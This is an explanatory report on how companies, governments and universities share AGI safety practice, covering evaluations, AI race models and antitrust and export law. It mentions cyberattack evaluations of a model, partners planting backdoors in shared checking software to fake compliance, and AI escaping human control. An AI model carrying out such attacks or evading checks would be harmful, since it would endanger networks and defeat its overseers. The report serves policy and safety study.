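# Public-private and international collaboration on AGI research, and the sharing of safety practice across borders

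## Who works on AGI and what they could share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several leading companies say they aim to build it. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build these models but lack some of the information and independence needed to check them and keep them safe. Governments hold secret information about weapons and hostile states, and universities employ researchers who can examine a company's claims without being paid by it. Public-private collaboration on AGI means that companies, governments and universities pool their resources. International collaboration means that they do so across borders.

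### Where frontier AI comes from

A few American companies develop the most capable AI models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that ranks models on its own index, every frontier model between 2023 and about the start of 2026 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to fourteen months. American models still led in late November 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. The other main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Rankings change quickly. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according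 to The Korea Times article *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Moonshot planned to put Kimi K3's weights online eleven days after launch, for anyone to download and modify. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and sells access through an interface it controls.

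Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones depend on who measures the gap. In spring 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models and found the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long before each major open-weight release a closed model had first scored as well. Most lags were between two and six months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's was 64 days.

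Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. CAISI included private ones, on which V4 Pro did worse than in DeepSeek's own report. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, which is a reason to trust the longer estimate, though CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. By any of these estimates, if only American companies followed a safety practice, models not covered by it would reach similar ability within about a year.

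### What each party holds

Companies hold the compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Chinese companies work with far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

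Universities stopped competing to build the most advanced AI models some time ago. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at 10,000 times that used for GPT-2, and judged that no academic group could raise the money for future training runs. Companies also employ the people who know how a given model was developed, including the failed attempts that are never published.

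Governments have, first of all, the power to compel. Belfield sorted the requirements governments were imposing or drafting in 2024 into four kinds: companies must announce large training runs beforehand, describe their security, report big data centres and foreign cloud customers, and hand over safety test results. Such rules would apply to perhaps five to ten companies. They are also easier to enforce than most rules about software, because frontier training needs scarce chips, and many steps in the supply chain for those chips have only one to three firms. A government that controls the chips can make access to them depend on good behaviour.

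Governments also have classified knowledge and public money. A company can use textbooks to test whether its model would help someone build a chemical weapon, but unlike a state weapons laboratory, it cannot easily tell which missing detail would turn a failed attempt into a working one.

Much of this expertise now reaches AI developers through national AI institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that it has tracked what AI models can do in cyberattacks since 2023 and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The United States has CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted in July 2026 that independent research organisations or university partnerships do similar work elsewhere.

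Universities can still offer independence and research methods. Their researchers can publish an unwelcome finding about a product without harming their employer's sales, and some of the tests governments rely on began in university laboratories. They are also more used to working across borders than governments are. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that researchers in the United States and China write more papers together than those of any other two countries. Even so, Americans do most AI safety research without foreign co-authors.

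### Five things they can share

Collaborators can share methods, test results, access to models, compute and people. One test in the summer of 2026 involved several of these.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and published the results a week after the model's launch in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, they told the model to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for tripping an alarm, so a completed attack is evidence of danger to small, badly protected firms but weaker evidence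 of danger to others.

Another part used ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, but it never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Methods like this are easy to share. Institutes in several countries have run a joint exercise using two software tools for evaluations, UK AISI's Inspect and Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI), which comes from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

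Test results are also easy to share, but their value depends on the testers' access to the model. For the closed American models in the comparison, the testers had versions with the safeguards switched off, which show the most a model can do. They could run only some of the tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Their overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings.

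Kimi K3 was already on the market when the two institutes published. In pre-release testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. CAISI signed agreements for such testing with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where the government's weapons and cyber experts can use what they know.

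Anyone who can put enough questions to a model can also train a second model on the answers, a technique called distillation. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models on a large scale, The Korea Times reported. Several of the leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation. Whether or not the accusations are true, the risk of distillation gives companies a commercial reason to limit access, even for safety researchers.

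Sharing compute, unlike sharing knowledge, costs the owner money every day, because the owner cannot use processor time while it is lent to a university. The owner can stop lending at any moment, whereas nobody can take back a method after explaining it. The borrower may also use the machines for something other than safety work, so the owner needs some way to notice.

People are the hardest to confine to one purpose, because they bring everything they know. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998 that drew on local talent. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical to train. Bucknall and colleagues consider it a major advance for the whole field. It improved AI capabilities, and both the United States and China benefited.

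### Safety practice and capability research

Safety practice is knowledge of how to keep AI from doing harm, such as how to test a model for dangerous skills or protect its weights from theft. A method becomes a best practice when several competent organizations recommend it. Capability research is work on making models do more. A company can tell a competitor how it screens staff with access to its weights without giving up much that it could have sold, but explaining how it trained its best model would give away the product.

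Some knowledge belongs to both kinds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers use it to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also makes models better at following ordinary instructions, and so more useful and easier to sell. Bucknall and colleagues give it as an example of safety work with "capability externalities", meaning performance gains that accompany gains in safety. A benchmark such as ExploitBench also belongs to both kinds, since a list of attacks that reveals how dangerous a model is could also help someone train a better attacker.

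Other safety knowledge doesn't improve a model's performance but is still dangerous to share. To test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, somebody has to write the questions and know the right answers. Those answers are an information hazard, which means true information that can do harm when it spreads.

Bucknall and colleagues examined the risks of rival states doing safety research together. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere or help the rival catch up. It might expose secrets that have little to do with AI, as when a study of AI-driven cyberattacks requires a detailed account of a country's own networks. A partner could also plant a backdoor, or hidden means of access, in software that both sides use. The researchers found common protocols and verification research comparatively safe. Common protocols mostly record what everyone already knows, while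 verification research develops technical ways to confirm claims such as how much compute a training run used. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations looked riskier to them.

The ranking rests more on argument than on any record of past leaks. It also leaves out the benefits, so a riskier area may still be the better one to work in. The ranking is about cooperation between rivals, and allies have less reason to fear a leaked secret or a planted backdoor. The British and American institutes, for example, do evaluations together.

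### The arrangements

Agreeing on a goal is much easier than working on it together. Bucknall and colleagues call the first coordination and the second collaboration. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed a statement on AI in Seoul in 2024, affirming shared intentions that each would pursue separately. The British and American institutes collaborate when they test a model together. The Atlantic Council complains that governments have become very good at coordination but have neglected the institutions that collaboration requires. The arrangements below include both, and few have the force of law.

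| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | A company and a national AI institute | Access to models, test results | Mostly not; US companies sign agreements by choice |
| Joint testing exercises | The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) | Methods, test results | No |
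| Information-sharing between companies | Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies fund | Safety methods, warnings about threats | Only by contract among members |
| Codes, reporting and audits | Companies, governments, auditors | Methods, accounts of company practice | In part: the EU's AI Act is law, the G7's Hiroshima code is voluntary |
| Summit pledges | Governments and companies | Promises, published safety plans | No |
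| Scientific assessments | Experts, with the backing of governments, the EU and the UN | Reviews of the evidence | No |
| Academic funding and computing | Governments, companies, universities | Money, compute | Only the terms of each grant |
| Joint laboratories | Governments, companies and universities, in one country or several | People, compute, sometimes models | By contract or treaty; a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded international laboratory, is still a proposal |
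| US-China channels | Officials, and experts who speak for themselves (Track II dialogues) | Views on risk, ideas for verification | No |

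## When sharing knowledge between competitors lowers risk

Two kinds of knowledge pass between competitors in these arrangements. One is how to make AI safer, for example by testing a model or training it to refuse harmful requests. The other is how far along each competitor is. A published test result can contain both. The British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 showed other institutes a method and showed every rival laboratory roughly where Moonshot stood. In game theorists' models, either kind of sharing can raise or lower the risk of a disaster.

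### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first true AI, on the assumption that it will be very powerful. Their model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is small, a team can win by skimping on precautions.
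- s is the level of safety precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is c − s, so each unit of precaution lowers the score by one unit. Only the team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could gain by changing its own choice alone, which depends on what the teams know.

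In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its precautions, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en). In the second case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so more capable teams are more careful. In the third case, every team knows every team's capability, and the leader chooses s = ∆/e, where ∆ is the capability gap between the top two teams. If any of these formulas gives a value above 1, s is 1.

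Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with µ = 2 and e = 1. If neither team knows either team's capability, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows its own capability, the stronger team chooses a precaution level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.

The risk rises if the leader and its rival can see each other. If the leader keeps its precautions at 0.75, its score is also 0.75, and the rival can beat that by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.45. The rival will do so because it prefers a 45% chance of success to defeat, which it values at zero. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its precautions to 0.3. The rival could then overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 70%.

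The same knowledge helps when the teams are far apart. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.5, a leader that can see the gap takes full precautions, whereas one that knows only its own strength runs a 10% risk. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
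| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column and makes the open race safer than the secretive one. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about their capabilities when enmity and µ are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They also recommend joint projects and mergers, which reduce enmity and the number of teams. They admit that these recommendations can conflict, since secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

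### When the better team might still lose

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck, which real research involves. If k is a state's capability minus its precautions, the first of two states wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.3 in k gives a 57% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

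In the model, with high enmity (0.9) and µ at 1.44, open information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains little, so even closely matched rivals become careful once they can see where the others stand. In a secretive race, weak competitors keep taking risks because they don't know how far behind they are.

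Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Soviet rockets. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. An honest and believable disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and it made the Americans speed up their own satellite programme. These examples were chosen to fit the model, so they don't test it. They also lead to very different lessons despite involving the same country's rockets in the same month, which suggests the model would be hard to apply during a race.

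They also find that both sides take fewer precautions if the loser of the race deploys its technology too, and so can also cause the disaster. Each side's precautions slow only itself, but part of the benefit goes to its rival.

### When competitors spend the gain on speed

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies safety knowledge using a model in which two states learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. For both states, a disaster is worse than losing the race.

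In one example, enmity between two states is fairly low (0.3) and one state is a step ahead. If the most powerful version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster at each deployment, both states can wait, and if the laggard catches up they both deploy the weaker version. If a discovery cuts that chance to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful version immediately. With the example's other settings, the discovery raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Economists use the term "risk compensation" for people taking more risks when an activity becomes safer.

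Risk compensation matters less between bitter enemies. They may already be willing to deploy their most dangerous technology, so making it safer is a gain. Stafford and colleagues conclude that small safety advances are more likely to backfire when enmity is low. They advise researchers to consider holding back partial results until the improvement is large, or to make a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead.

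They also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. A state that is behind but still has a fair chance with its current technology may gamble on deploying it early. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it may become more careful. The results differ because states in this model can wait and learn, while teams in the earlier model choose their precautions only once. Helping a state that is behind catch up can reduce the danger, but it can also turn a competitor that had given up into one that takes risks.

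Sharing safety knowledge would probably seldom make things worse overall. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model, developed with several of the same researchers, in which a net increase in risk requires two restrictive assumptions: the safety improvement must work at every level of performance, and a particular formula must decide who wins. Competitors usually trade part of the safety gain for more performance, as cyclists may ride faster with a helmet on, though competition can use up all of it. A developer already working at the limit of what it can build cannot trade any of the gain for more performance, so all of it goes to safety. Sharing may therefore do the most good with the least careful developers.

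These models also leave out that faster development reduces the time available for safety research. Researchers use today's AI systems to study how to make the next ones safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have each generation of systems for half as long. If sharing a safety method leads everyone to speed up, more safety research could be lost than the method contributed.

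*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one way around the problem, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries if the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. Its precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though alliances also explain part of this restraint. Knowledge works better than money in such a bargain. A laggard that took one large payment could resume racing, and a leader making regular payments would stop once it was far enough ahead. A laggard that keeps receiving knowledge remains able to race, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. When the rewards of winning are high, however, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

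### How well the models fit in 2026

In all the race models, the race ends when somebody wins. Frontier AI companies have so far competed through successive product launches, and one that falls behind can recover with its next model. A race with a final winner becomes more plausible if the first AGI could improve itself very quickly and give its owner a lasting advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this possibility seriously, but they also cite analysts who doubt it, including some who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

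In 2026, competitors know more about each other than the private version of the models assumes, but less than the public version does. Anyone can test a released AI system, but estimates of the Chinese lag still differ widely, and outsiders rarely see what a company has not released. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two rivals could therefore each believe they were ahead.

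The assumption that a disaster harms everyone fits an AI that escapes human control or helps somebody start a pandemic. It fits less well when the maker of a faulty system bears most of the damage, though Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still hold in that case. The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster fits badly, because many companies deploy powerful models at the same time and some publish the weights. The version in which the loser also contributes to the risk is closer to the truth, and the danger is greater in that version.

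The level of enmity depends on which competitors are involved. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers under the same laws, and a disaster at one would probably harm the other. The American and Chinese governments have more to fear from each other's success than these companies do, even though they hold talks on AI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn that the United States could provoke a race by acting as if one had already begun.

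Nobody has measured the decisiveness of AI development. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that decisiveness is low in new fields and rises as the goal gets closer, publishing what models can do is probably safer now than in the last months before AGI. That is a reason to set up disclosure early and to decide in advance what to keep confidential later.

### Which research rivals could share

The race models treat safety knowledge as one substance. Bucknall and colleagues divided it into four areas and rated each for the four risks they saw in cooperation between rival states. Their ratings run from minimal to moderate:

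| Research area | Advances dangerous capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
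| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

For protocols, the remaining danger is political, since governments sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own companies.

In verification research, the parties can agree in advance what an inspector may learn. The Open Skies Treaty did this for military observation flights by limiting the resolution of the cameras. An inspector counting chips in a data centre might still notice how the building is guarded, and a partner could hide a flaw in the checking software so that it can fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

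Evaluations are riskier to share because testers try to get a model's best possible performance, and developers can use the same techniques. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to build that skill into a model a way to measure progress. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk.

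Shared computers can run almost anything, including weapons research, but a partner's misuse is easier to notice when both sides operate the machine. Risk also varies within each area of collaboration. For example, evaluation software such as Inspect reveals little about any country's secrets.

The criteria cover leaks and sabotage but not risk compensation, in which a rival uses genuine safety knowledge to deploy sooner. Protocols may also score well partly because sharing them reveals so little to the other side. The case for cooperating on verification is stronger, since rivals would need it to check any agreement to slow down.

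### Whether safety and capability can be separated

Safety knowledge is only partly a public good, although people who favour wide sharing often call it one. Economists use the term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. Safety knowledge fails the second condition because a company can keep a method secret. But disasters cross borders, so the company also gains when its rivals use the method.

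The best precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

The opposing view is that AI has no such device, because whatever makes a model safer also makes it better. RLHF is the usual example. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) accepts that no definition cleanly separates alignment work, which aims to make AI do what people intend, from capability work. It gives the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which can serve both. It still proposes a fund that would pay only for projects with a low measured correlation with capability. This treats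 the two kinds of work as separable by degree, which seems right, though a new technique may be hard to measure before its results are out.

Some methods improve safety and affect almost nothing else. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added artificial texts to the material a model first learns from, to make it better disposed before the usual safety training. The model's alignment improved and its general abilities barely changed. The method needed no new algorithm, so another developer could copy it without learning how to build a stronger model. It also weakens the race models' assumption that every precaution slows a team down. Even in a race, developers are more likely to adopt a precaution that barely slows them down.

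Safety research can sometimes be separated from capabilities research, but RLHF shows that this isn't always possible. A shared method can also do harm without improving a rival's models. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for making AI obey its operators plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they work equally well for an operator with bad intentions. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns similarly that alignment methods could be deliberately misused. Neither paper concludes that the work should stop, since badly aligned systems are dangerous too. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that papers on alignment techniques include a short assessment of how a malicious user could exploit them.

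## Laws and security rules that limit what can be shared

When a company wants to share a safety method, competition law restricts what it can agree with its rivals, and export controls restrict what it can send abroad or show to foreigners at home. Trade-secret law and classification protect what companies and governments want to keep to themselves. Few laws deal with information hazards, so people with dangerous knowledge usually have to decide for themselves what to withhold.

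### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown of AI development could count as limiting output, in which case a safety motive would be unlikely to make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, rejecting the defence that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

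On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down until safety research catches up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call the same day. Nine days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Part of Amodei's plan, placing independent evaluators inside each company, needs no agreement between rivals. But companies would have to agree on the common checkpoints he also proposed, such as requiring a model with a certain hacking ability to pass certain safety tests before anyone developed it further. Amodei wrote that some coordination of this kind would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

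It is unclear how broad an antitrust exemption the companies have requested. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow, while Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that companies sought a broad exemption from both Congress and regulators. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made the "moat-digging" remark and suspects that the leading companies want protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The EU's top antitrust official thinks competition reduces the risk from AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The race models suggest that competition increases the risk.

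Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too. Almost none of the respondents to a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted Congress to write one, though many wanted official guidance. One respondent cited the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The dispute is mainly about a coordinated slowdown, which would probably need an exemption. Companies can already exchange warnings and test methods without one.

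American companies have several lawful ways to cooperate. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* extends this reasoning to model weaknesses, incident reports and defensive techniques. It treats sharing release dates, training spending and model capabilities as more likely to break the law. This makes test results for unreleased models awkward to share.

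A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The department answers in a business review letter, and it reopened this service in July 2026. Four weeks later, it withdrew a letter it had issued to a firm in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*), so a company can't count on its letter remaining in effect. A letter also doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

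The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government within 90 days pay only actual damages if they lose a case, instead of the usual triple damages. The Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research, so it suits a shared safety laboratory much better than an agreement to slow down research.

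EU law is similar. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, joint research is acceptable, but exchanging future prices or production plans is a serious infringement. A companion regulation exempts joint research by competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%, provided they all get access to the results. Several leading AI companies together could easily exceed that share, and they would then have to show that their project was lawful. The Commission also punishes agreements to hold a technology back. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to slow AI development would also involve competitors promising not to outdo each other, although it would aim to make the product safer, whereas the diesel agreement made it more harmful.

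### The cybersecurity information-sharing law

Since 2015, companies that warn each other about computer attacks have had the protection of a US law, which is firmer than guidance. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempts these warnings from antitrust liability and freedom-of-information requests. Companies keep trade-secret protection for what they share, and federal agencies can use the information only for cybersecurity. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the law with helping the United States respond to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking campaign against telecoms networks. The FBI and its partners passed information from that response to 80 other countries.

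The law has become unreliable because Congress renews it for only a few months at a time. It lapsed in October 2025 and again at the end of January 2026. The current extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A defence bill that the House has passed would extend the law to 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating it by early November. The last extension came in a stopgap spending law, and negotiators had still not agreed on the next one in early December, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal over free speech concerns. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports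 that the law's protections are essential to Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse where companies and agencies use AI to help find and fix software flaws.

Even when it is in force, the law may not cover every AI warning. It easily covers a report that a model has broken into a company's network, but it is a poorer fit for a warning about a trick that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a virus, since nobody has attacked a computer system.

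### Export controls

The US Export Administration Regulations cover knowledge as well as goods, so emailing a technical document abroad can be an export. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's own country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". This rule applies to universities as well as companies, but it doesn't cover sharing with permanent residents. The regulations don't cover material that is already public or basic research intended for publication. A researcher may therefore need a licence to share unpublished details with a foreign colleague, even if the finding itself can be published freely.

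In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed the first controls on model weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and required a licence to send their weights anywhere in the world. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. BIS didn't believe that any existing model met the definition. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

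A new rule removed the US control on model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and no published US rule now singles them out. The government can still restrict weights, or access to a model, by writing to a company. It did so in June 2026, forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* describes an unpublished letter that required licences for access by any foreign person. A company planning a foreign partnership may therefore have to stop even if no published rule prevents it.

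The same November rule now requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to organisations based in China or about 20 other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also counts computing that a customer elsewhere uses to train models for a Chinese company. Many safety experiments need far fewer chips, but a large shared cluster with a Chinese partner would probably need a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access has not become law.

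### Trade secrets and classified information

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company that tells a competitor its secret without a confidentiality agreement can lose that protection. Companies usually solve this with a contract that limits who can see the information and what they can use it for, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum have done. A contract lets the owner sue after a leak, but it can't make the information secret again. Some of what a company knows may also belong to its suppliers or customers, who would have to consent to sharing it.

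Classification rules bind governments and the people they clear to see secret information. An official who knows how a hostile state is trying to make a weapon generally can't tell an uncleared engineer at an AI company, even if the engineer could use the information to block that state's requests. Government experts can work around this by testing the company's model, as CAISI's agreements allow, and telling the company only their conclusions.

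Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that companies see how people misuse their models and agencies see what hostile states want, but they have no permanent channel for combining this information at a classified level. Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, with cleared staff from both sides and secure computers, that would focus on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The centre would help companies with cleared staff far more than universities or foreign partners, because sharing classified information abroad also requires agreements between governments.

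US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment it exists, even if no government employee produced it. A company that wrote sufficiently good test questions about bomb design could therefore create classified information it has no right to hold. US law has no equivalent rule for information about dangerous biology.

### Information hazards

Occasionally a government uses other laws to control dangerous knowledge. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier objected that basic research was exempt, but he applied for the licence and received it. More often, scientists, companies and journals decide whether to share such knowledge.

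Testers can often share what they learned from dangerous material without sharing the material. They can publish a model's score and keep the questions secret. They can also describe how experts wrote and checked the questions, so that others can write their own. Outsiders then have to trust a test they can't inspect, but letting a few independent experts examine it under supervision can reduce this problem.

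### Four items for a partner abroad

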